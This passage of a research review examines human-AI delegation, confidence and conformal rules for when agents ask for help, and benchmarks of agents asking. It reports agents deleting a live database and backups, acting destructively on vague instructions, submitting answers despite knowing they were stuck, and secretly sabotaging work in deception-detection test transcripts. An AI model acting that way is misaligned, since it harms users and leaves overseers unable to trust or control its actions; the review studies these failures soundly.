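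So people could have corrected about 85 of the AI's errors, but the best rule gained only four right answers, three in factual research and one in graduate-level science. This gain may be luck. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect so small, and the 69.3% is the best result from several rules scored on the test questions themselves. Experts might have done much better than these participants on the science questions, but asking three experts about each one would cost far more.

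### Why confidence did not find the errors

The people were 19 points less accurate than the AI, so if they were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, the AI was right and they were wrong on 27.9%. The AI was therefore right on about 76% of the questions that exactly one of them got right. To beat full automation, a rule had to pick out groups of questions where the people were right more often than the AI.

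Low confidence did not identify such groups, because the questions the AI was unsure about were hard for people too. Xu and colleagues looked separately at the questions with the lowest confidence in each collection, 122 of which were in the test set. The AI got 37.7% of these right and the people 35.2%. Delegating all of them would have corrected 19 of the AI's errors and replaced 22 of its right answers with wrong ones. The other 66 or so errors that people could have corrected were on questions where the AI was more confident, so a rule that delegates only the least confident questions would miss them.

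Confidence was least useful in the deception detection tasks, where people and the AI read transcripts and judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues tried 39 measures of confidence, about half of them recalibrated, on 306 transcripts. The best had an AUC of 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Yet people had a lot to contribute. In one of the three deception collections, which includes AI agents secretly sabotaging their work, either the people or the AI, but not both, were right on about 60% of the transcripts. People noticed behavior that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI noticed sabotage hidden in routine steps, such as a wrong payment amount. In factual research, all 12 questions that only people got right needed a single lookup, such as finding Catherine Deneuve's oldest film, while the AI was better at questions that required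 linking several facts.

These patterns suggest delegating by type of case instead of by confidence. But they are weak evidence for a working rule, because they come from reading a few dozen questions after the results were known.

Delegation faces obstacles besides the AI's large lead. Shi and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, ran a larger one in which people and AI were closer in accuracy. On 3,957 questions about AI safety and related tasks, the majority of three people was right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, so perfect delegation would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. When exactly one of them was right, it was the AI only 55% of the time, so a delegation rule did not have to be very good to help.

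Even so, delegation did not help on average. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, recalibration method and human-AI pairing. For each combination, they used the rule that did best on the test questions, which favours delegation. Some combinations gained and others lost, and the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI alone. They also had a language model choose between the human and the AI from the content of each question, to test whether the patterns noticed in the earlier study could guide delegation. Overall, they report that delegation did not consistently improve accuracy across tasks. The 12.7% is higher than it would be on typical tasks, because they excluded tasks on which AI scored 70% or more in screening.

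An organisation could instead pass difficult cases to a second AI. In the same study, a perfect choice between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have been right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for a perfect choice between one of the models and the people. The two models made the same mistakes more often than a model and the people did. People could therefore improve accuracy more than a second model could, though a second model costs far less to use.

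### When people see the AI's answers

Delegation could presumably achieve higher accuracy if the people were more accurate, so Xu and colleagues also tried helping them on the low-confidence questions. In one version, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. The table shows where the improvement came from.

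| | People without help | People who saw the AI's two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The gain in the first row is useless for delegation, because the AI had already answered those questions correctly. The gain in the second row is small enough to be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

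In the other version, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to people and combined the answers. This helped with factual research, where each lookup could be done separately. But across all the low-confidence test questions, majority accuracy fell from 35.2% to 29.5%, and all 17 answers about deception were wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor had tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The smaller questions were about weeds and groundcover plants, and none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Neither kind of help improved delegation on the full test set.

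Shi and colleagues found a larger loss. When people saw three possible answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. This cuts the opportunity for people to correct Sonnet from 12.7% of all questions to about 7%. The comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. Still, an organisation that judges an interface by people's overall accuracy could easily choose one that makes them correct fewer of the AI's errors.

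### Replacing GPT-4o with a stronger model

The fact-checking experiment of 2024 found a modest benefit from delegation when the AI was GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues have since estimated the effect of delegation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, which could search the web. The table gives their predictions for 5,000 statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
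| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's rating | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share delegated under the best policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best policy still delegates about one statement in seven, but its advantage over full automation shrinks from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Most of the delegated statements have ratings close to those at which the AI and people do equally well. Per 1,000 statements, people would make 139 judgments to prevent about four errors, or roughly 35 judgments per error. Participants spent about 45 seconds on each statement, so preventing one error would take about 26 minutes of work.

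Agarwal and colleagues reused V, the human accuracy they had measured at each rating in 2024, instead of running a new experiment with people. They changed only how often the AI gives each rating. This assumes that people who see a rating of 0.5 from Sol would be as accurate as people who saw the same rating from GPT-4o.

That is doubtful, because the participants had internet access and GPT-4o did not. A quick search might settle a statement that GPT-4o rated 0.5. If Sol has already searched and is still unsure, a person who searches will probably add less, so even the 0.4 points may be too high.

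Errors in the answer key matter more as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the key and found the key wrong or ambiguous on 12 of them. If that share holds generally, Sol's real error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%, and some of the predicted benefit from people may come from their agreeing with a faulty key. However, Sol's stated probabilities were often rounded, so a finer measure of its confidence might help select better statements to delegate.

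### Why the older evidence on advice does not settle this

In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone, but in nearly all of its experiments the AI advised a person who made the final decision. That person can overrule the AI on every case, including those where it is most reliable, whereas under delegation the AI's decision is final on the cases it does not delegate.

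For Sol, with the same people and AI, advice on every statement is predicted to do 3.4 points worse than full automation, while delegation is predicted to do slightly better. Delegation can therefore help a little even when advice does poorly.

The two arrangements also differ in the answers they can produce. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that when a human and an AI exchange information, they may settle on an answer that neither gave at first. Delegation can't do this when the human works alone, since the final answer is always one of the two. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) make the same distinction between delegation and combining two judgments in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* In seven clinical case studies of combined judgment, they found a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI advantage can discourage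 people from correcting the AI's errors. Delegating a case without showing the AI's answer should avoid this trap, although people may still react to having received the case.

### What the formal bounds rule out

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examines when any way of combining human and AI answers can outperform the better of the two alone. It considers only rules that use each party's answer and confidence, and it models confidence as a noisy signal that follows a bell curve. In this model, a combination can do better only if the correlation between human and AI errors is below a threshold. Above that threshold, most disagreements occur where both are unsure, so their confidence gives too little information about which of them is right.

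The threshold has a simple form only when both parties are equally accurate and only slightly better than chance. It is then roughly equal to their accuracy, so two parties who are each right 55% of the time need an error correlation below about 0.55. The formula is exact only near chance. For two parties who are each right 80% of the time, it gives a threshold of 3.2, which is impossible for a correlation, although the paper's plain-language explanation uses 0.8. The formula is therefore unsuitable for calculating a threshold when the AI is much more accurate than people.

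The correlation between the AI's errors and people's errors is hard to interpret when the AI is much more accurate. Suppose an AI errs on 5% of cases and people err on 30%, including every case that the AI gets wrong. Delegating cases to people would then never correct an AI error, yet the correlation is only 0.35. An organisation would learn more from counting the cases that only the people get right.

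The impossibility result also does not cover rules that use facts about a case other than confidence, such as a clinic's rule to delegate blurred photographs or a platform's rule to send Portuguese posts to a Portuguese speaker. Guo and colleagues also exclude discussions in which people and AI develop new answers together. So the theorem helps explain why confidence-based delegation can fail even when people know things the AI does not, but it does not show that delegation to less accurate decision-makers must fail.

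### Asking people for part of a judgment

A more encouraging result comes from peer review, where people can judge only parts of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tried to predict the average reviewer score for each of about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A language model rated every paper on ten aspects, such as originality and strength of evidence. The system could then obtain human judgments on a few of these aspects, and a statistical model combined everything into a predicted score.

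In the linear version of their method, the value of asking about a single aspect is:

> (weight of the new information in the final score)² × (variation in human judgments that the AI's ratings do not explain)

Asking people about a paper's clarity adds little if the AI can already predict their answers. Asking about originality adds more if the AI predicts those judgments badly and they strongly affect the score. A rule that chose aspects based only on where people and the AI seemed likely to disagree did worse, because some disagreements hardly affect the score.

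When GPT-5-mini predicted the overall score directly, it was off by 1.9 points on average. A statistical model based on its ten ratings was off by about 0.7, and adding human judgment on one well-chosen aspect reduced the error to below 0.55. With the two OpenAI models tested, most rules needed human judgment on only two or three aspects to match a prediction based on all ten human judgments. The claim that 20% to 30% of the human input achieves nearly the same accuracy as a full review is based on this result.

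The saving in reviewers' time could be much smaller. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the judgments from complete reviews that people had already written, rather than asking reviewers about selected aspects. A reviewer who judges only a paper's originality must still read most of it. The best rules also used human judgments on the same aspects of every paper. Choosing the aspects separately for each paper did noticeably worse, probably because there was too little data to learn from. The study therefore gives more support to dividing human effort unevenly within a task than to deciding case by case.

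It also differs from the other tests because the reviewers' own score counted as the correct answer, whether or not they were right about the papers. The AI therefore could not be more accurate than the reviewers as a group. Human judgment remains valuable on such tasks however capable the AI becomes, because the aim is to find out what particular people think.

### Private information and accountability

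People may also have information about a case that the AI lacks. Researchers call these broken-leg cases, after psychologist Paul Meehl's example in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. Campagner and colleagues treat such cases as uncommon but possible even when the algorithm is better on average.

Tests like those of Xu and colleagues mostly leave out this advantage, because people and the AI answer the same written question, so the tests probably understate what a family doctor or a local loan officer could add. A more capable model does not remove the advantage unless someone gives it the missing information. Providing that information may take less work than delegating the case.

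Accountability can justify delegating a decision to a human even when the AI is more accurate. A patient or defendant may be entitled to a decision from someone who can explain it and answer for it. Tan and colleagues conclude that AI should not decide alone when the stakes are high, but their experiment can't establish this because it did not measure the harm from wrong decisions or compare ways of holding someone responsible.

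In the predictions for GPT-5.6 Sol, however, people who see the AI's rating and decide every statement make about 34 more errors per 1,000 statements than full automation would. An organisation might accept those extra errors in decisions about a person's liberty but not in routine fact-checking. It could also make a named official answerable for the delegation rule and its error rate, without requiring that official to decide each case.

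## When should an AI agent stop and ask a person?

An AI agent is a system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. An agent may take hundreds of linked actions to fulfil a single request, whereas the algorithms discussed so far decide separate cases. It can also delegate differently, by stopping to ask a question and carrying on with the answer, instead of handing over the whole job.

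Mistakes spread when later actions build on earlier ones. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself completes only about 61% of 50-step jobs without a mistake. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it turns out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

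Some mistakes are permanent. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS in which an agent that was reportedly working on a test version of the company's system deleted the live database and its backups.

Finally, the user may be the only person who knows the right answer. A panel of specialists can determine whether an eye photograph shows disease, but only the user can say which quarters they meant.

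### What a question is worth

Asking pays when the expected loss it avoids exceeds the cost of interrupting the person. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea from decision theory to language-model agents:

> value of a question = (expected outcome after hearing the answer) − (expected outcome of acting now)

The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the burden of asking. If the answer would remove all risk of a mistake, the question's value is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss the mistake would cause.

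Suppose a user tells an agent to delete "the old project folder", and two folders fit the description. For illustration, assume the agent has a 95% chance of picking the right one, and answering a question would take the user two minutes, including the time to get back to other work.

| | Move the folder to a recycle bin | Delete it permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if it is the wrong folder | 10 minutes | 40 hours |
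| Expected loss from acting now | 0.5 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Cost of asking | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Better choice | Act | Ask |
| Ask if the chance of a mistake is above | 20% | 0.083% |

This is Chow's rule again, and the agent should ask if its chance of a mistake exceeds the loss from asking divided by the loss from a mistake. For permanent deletion, it should act alone only if that chance is below about 1 in 1,200. Establishing this would take about 3,600 similar decisions without an error, so in practice it should always ask before deleting permanently. Better still, it could move the folder to the recycle bin, even though the user said "delete". The expected loss is then half a minute, less than the loss from asking.

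Dong and colleagues had language models estimate what the user might want, simulate the answers to possible questions, and calculate whether asking was worthwhile. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. When each question reduced the score by 0.05 points, the method scored 5.01 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best alternative, asking a fixed number of questions, scored 3.65, even though the researchers had chosen that number by trying several.

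With a penalty of 0.20 points per question, however, the method scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. Asking would not lower the average score of an agent that valued its questions correctly, so the model probably overestimated their value. The rule is sound but depends on good probability estimates, and the models' estimates were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

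### What carries over from the 2019 formulation

Raghu and colleagues' objective partly applies to agents. Human time is limited, so if a user has ten minutes to spare, the agent should ask the questions that avoid the most loss per minute. The weight λ on the algorithm's errors is also useful, but it has to vary by action. In the example, permanently deleting the wrong folder is 240 times as bad as moving it to the recycle bin.

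The formulation treats cases as independent, but each action an agent takes changes what it has to decide next, so it has no fixed batch of cases to sort by triage score. A person's answer may prevent mistakes in 30 later steps, or arrive too late to prevent any. Raghu and colleagues also assumed that a person who receives a case simply decides it, but an agent first has to notice that something is missing and then ask about it in a way the person can answer.

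### Robots that ask for help

An influential method for deciding when to ask comes from Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Their robots used a language model to plan. In one example, a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot then proceeds as follows:

1. The language model writes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
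2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. These options are the prediction set.
4. If the set holds one action, the robot carries it out. If it holds more, the robot asks the person to choose among them.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Ren and colleagues collected 400 example scenarios and labelled the correct option in each. For the set to contain the correct option at least 85% of the time, they would rank the examples by the probability the model gave the correct option, from highest to lowest, and use the 341st probability as the threshold (401 × 0.85, rounded up).

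Suppose this value is 0.20. A new scenario from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the probability that its correct option scores at least 0.20 is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.60 and the metal bowl 0.25, both are in the set, so the robot asks a person. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl is in the set, so the robot puts it in the microwave without asking.

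An unlucky sample could still produce a poor threshold, so Ren and colleagues aimed above their target to be 99% sure that the threshold from their sample would reach it. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, this means aiming for about 89%.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated. A worse model produces larger sets, so the agent asks for help more often. In kitchen scenarios with a target success rate of 85%, planning succeeded about 87% of the time with both Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but the agent needed help in 67% of scenarios with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

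The guarantee assumes that people always answer correctly and that the robot perceives its surroundings correctly and can carry out the chosen action. The kitchen robot using PaLM 2 completed only 76% of its tasks, although it had the right plan for 87%.

For a job with several steps, an 85% guarantee on each step would be too weak, since ten independent steps would all succeed only about 20% of the time. Ren and colleagues instead scored each example job by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step. If the step with the lowest probability in a new job reaches the threshold, all its other steps do too, so the guarantee covers the whole job.

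A robot arm sorting toy food used this method with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method with similar planning success asked for help at 72% of steps.

The method gives every failure the same weight, whether it is a metal bowl in the microwave or a block in the wrong place. To follow the cost-of-asking rule, an operator would have to set stricter targets for dangerous actions.

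Several newer systems build on this approach:

- **Training the planner.** *CoFineLLM* (2025) finetunes the language model for use with conformal prediction, and also sets its threshold by the worst step of each mission. Such training could make the sets smaller, so that the robot asks less.
- **Checking predicted results.** In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the system predicts what several possible actions would do and describes the results in words. A model that handles images and text then judges which action fits the instruction, and conformal prediction turns its judgments into a set.
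- **Finding the right object.** *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) applies conformal sets to perception, which Ren and colleagues took for granted. The robot checks possible objects with the user until it finds the right one. The paper also describes a policy that weighs the information from each action against the cost of interaction, much as Dong and colleagues do.

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also mentions work that separates ambiguity from difficulty as causes of uncertainty. The distinction matters because a user can easily tell a robot which bowl they meant, but may be no better than the robot at working out how to grip it.

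### Do agents notice what is missing?

Researchers test whether agents ask for help when they need it by removing information from tasks the agents can otherwise do. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 tasks in software engineering and database queries, most with three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements. Agents could question a simulated human, who answered only questions about a real gap. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, and the share of gaps it asked about.

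| Model | Database tasks, told everything | Had to ask | Gaps found | Software tasks, told everything | Had to ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

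The fall in success exaggerates how poor the models are at asking, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each of four independent gaps would ask about all four only 14% of the time. Still, the models missed most of the gaps in software tasks, and between 43% and 74% of their questions were irrelevant. These models date from early 2026, and later ones may do better.

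In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in 20,160 runs of 48 tasks. Nobody answered the agents' questions. If an agent asked a question during a run, the researchers estimated what an answer would have achieved by replacing that run's result with the same agent's results when it had full information.

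| Information left out | Finished the task | Finished without breaking a rule | Estimate if users had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules on what the agent may do | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The agents seldom asked about missing rules, so answering their questions would have helped little. This may be because agents ask mainly when they can't finish, and a missing rule, unlike a missing goal, doesn't stop them from finishing. An agent can't fairly be blamed for every rule that nobody mentioned, but only 33.7% of runs succeeded even when the instructions mentioned the rules ambiguously.

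How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents using a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete or ambiguous information, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses. Ji and colleagues found that the same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% with another. An organisation may therefore be able to get an agent to ask more often by changing only its harness.

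### Do stakes and timing affect when agents ask?

Under the cost-of-asking rule, an agent should act less readily when a mistake would do more damage. Ji and colleagues tested this with 69 kinds of task involved in running software systems, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task, varying how clearly it stated the action and its target, and whether a mistake would be contained or would spread to others and be irreversible.

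The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage would be contained and in 64.0% when it would be widespread. They did ask more often when the instruction did not identify the target. But when they acted on the vaguest instructions, they did what the user intended and nothing more in only 8.6% of runs, compared with 67.9% when the instruction named the target exactly.

These results are worrying, though most of the models were small, and the researchers had switched off the confirmations that users would normally see. The test environment also stayed the same, so the danger appeared only in the wording of the instruction.

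Agents respond better when told directly how much their questions would burden the user. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 incomplete tasks and told it either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was very busy. It asked 266 questions when told the user was waiting and 124 when told the user was busy. Questions raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 points with the busy user, so the agent kept about two thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions.

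It also matters when the agent gets the missing information. Gulati and colleagues supplied it at fixed points in a run, whether or not the agent had asked. On short tasks with software tools, agents that learned the goal after 10% of the expected number of actions succeeded 78% of the time, almost as often as those told at the start (80%). Success fell to 50% for agents that learned the goal after 30% of the expected actions, and to 39% after 70%, about the same as for agents that never learned it (40%).

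Gulati and colleagues conclude that information given to an agent in the second half of a run does more harm than good, but this does not hold for all their tasks. In software repair, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the expected actions still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. Each of these results covers only about 20 combinations of task and model. A late answer is presumably more useful when the agent can still redo the work.

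In a separate test on office tasks, agents could ask questions whenever they chose. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the instructions left out the goal of the task, questions asked at those points would often come too late.

An agent should often look around first instead of asking everything at the start, then ask before it builds anything on a guess. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 caught 61% of the gaps in a database task when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task.

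Training can improve an agent's decisions about when to ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions and penalised irrelevant ones. After training, the model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, though each test set had only 30 tasks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask questions before coding begins. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% but asked 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

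### Coding agents in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in real use the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) or to get approval (11%).

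These figures suggest that the agent responds to difficulty, but they don't show that it asks at the right moments. Anthropic warns that some of the agent's questions may be unnecessary. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and the agent could perhaps have asked for some of these.

Experienced users let the agent run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Many seem to replace routine approval with watching the agent and stepping in.

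Routine approval can waste a lot of attention. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, or about 14 requests for each refusal. Reviewing that many may be worthwhile if the refused actions were dangerous, but people who approve nearly everything may stop reading the requests.

The coding tool Cursor uses a second model to review its agent's actions. When the second model blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue without involving the user. About 7% of chats that use this review have at least one interruption. A low interruption rate is desirable only if the second model also stops most harmful actions.

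Asking before every irreversible action might take little of people's time. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That would mean about one question per 125 actions. The true share may differ, because Claude classified the actions without seeing their full context. The agents in Ji and colleagues' tests hardly reacted to warnings about damage, so the harness would probably have to enforce the rule to ask first.
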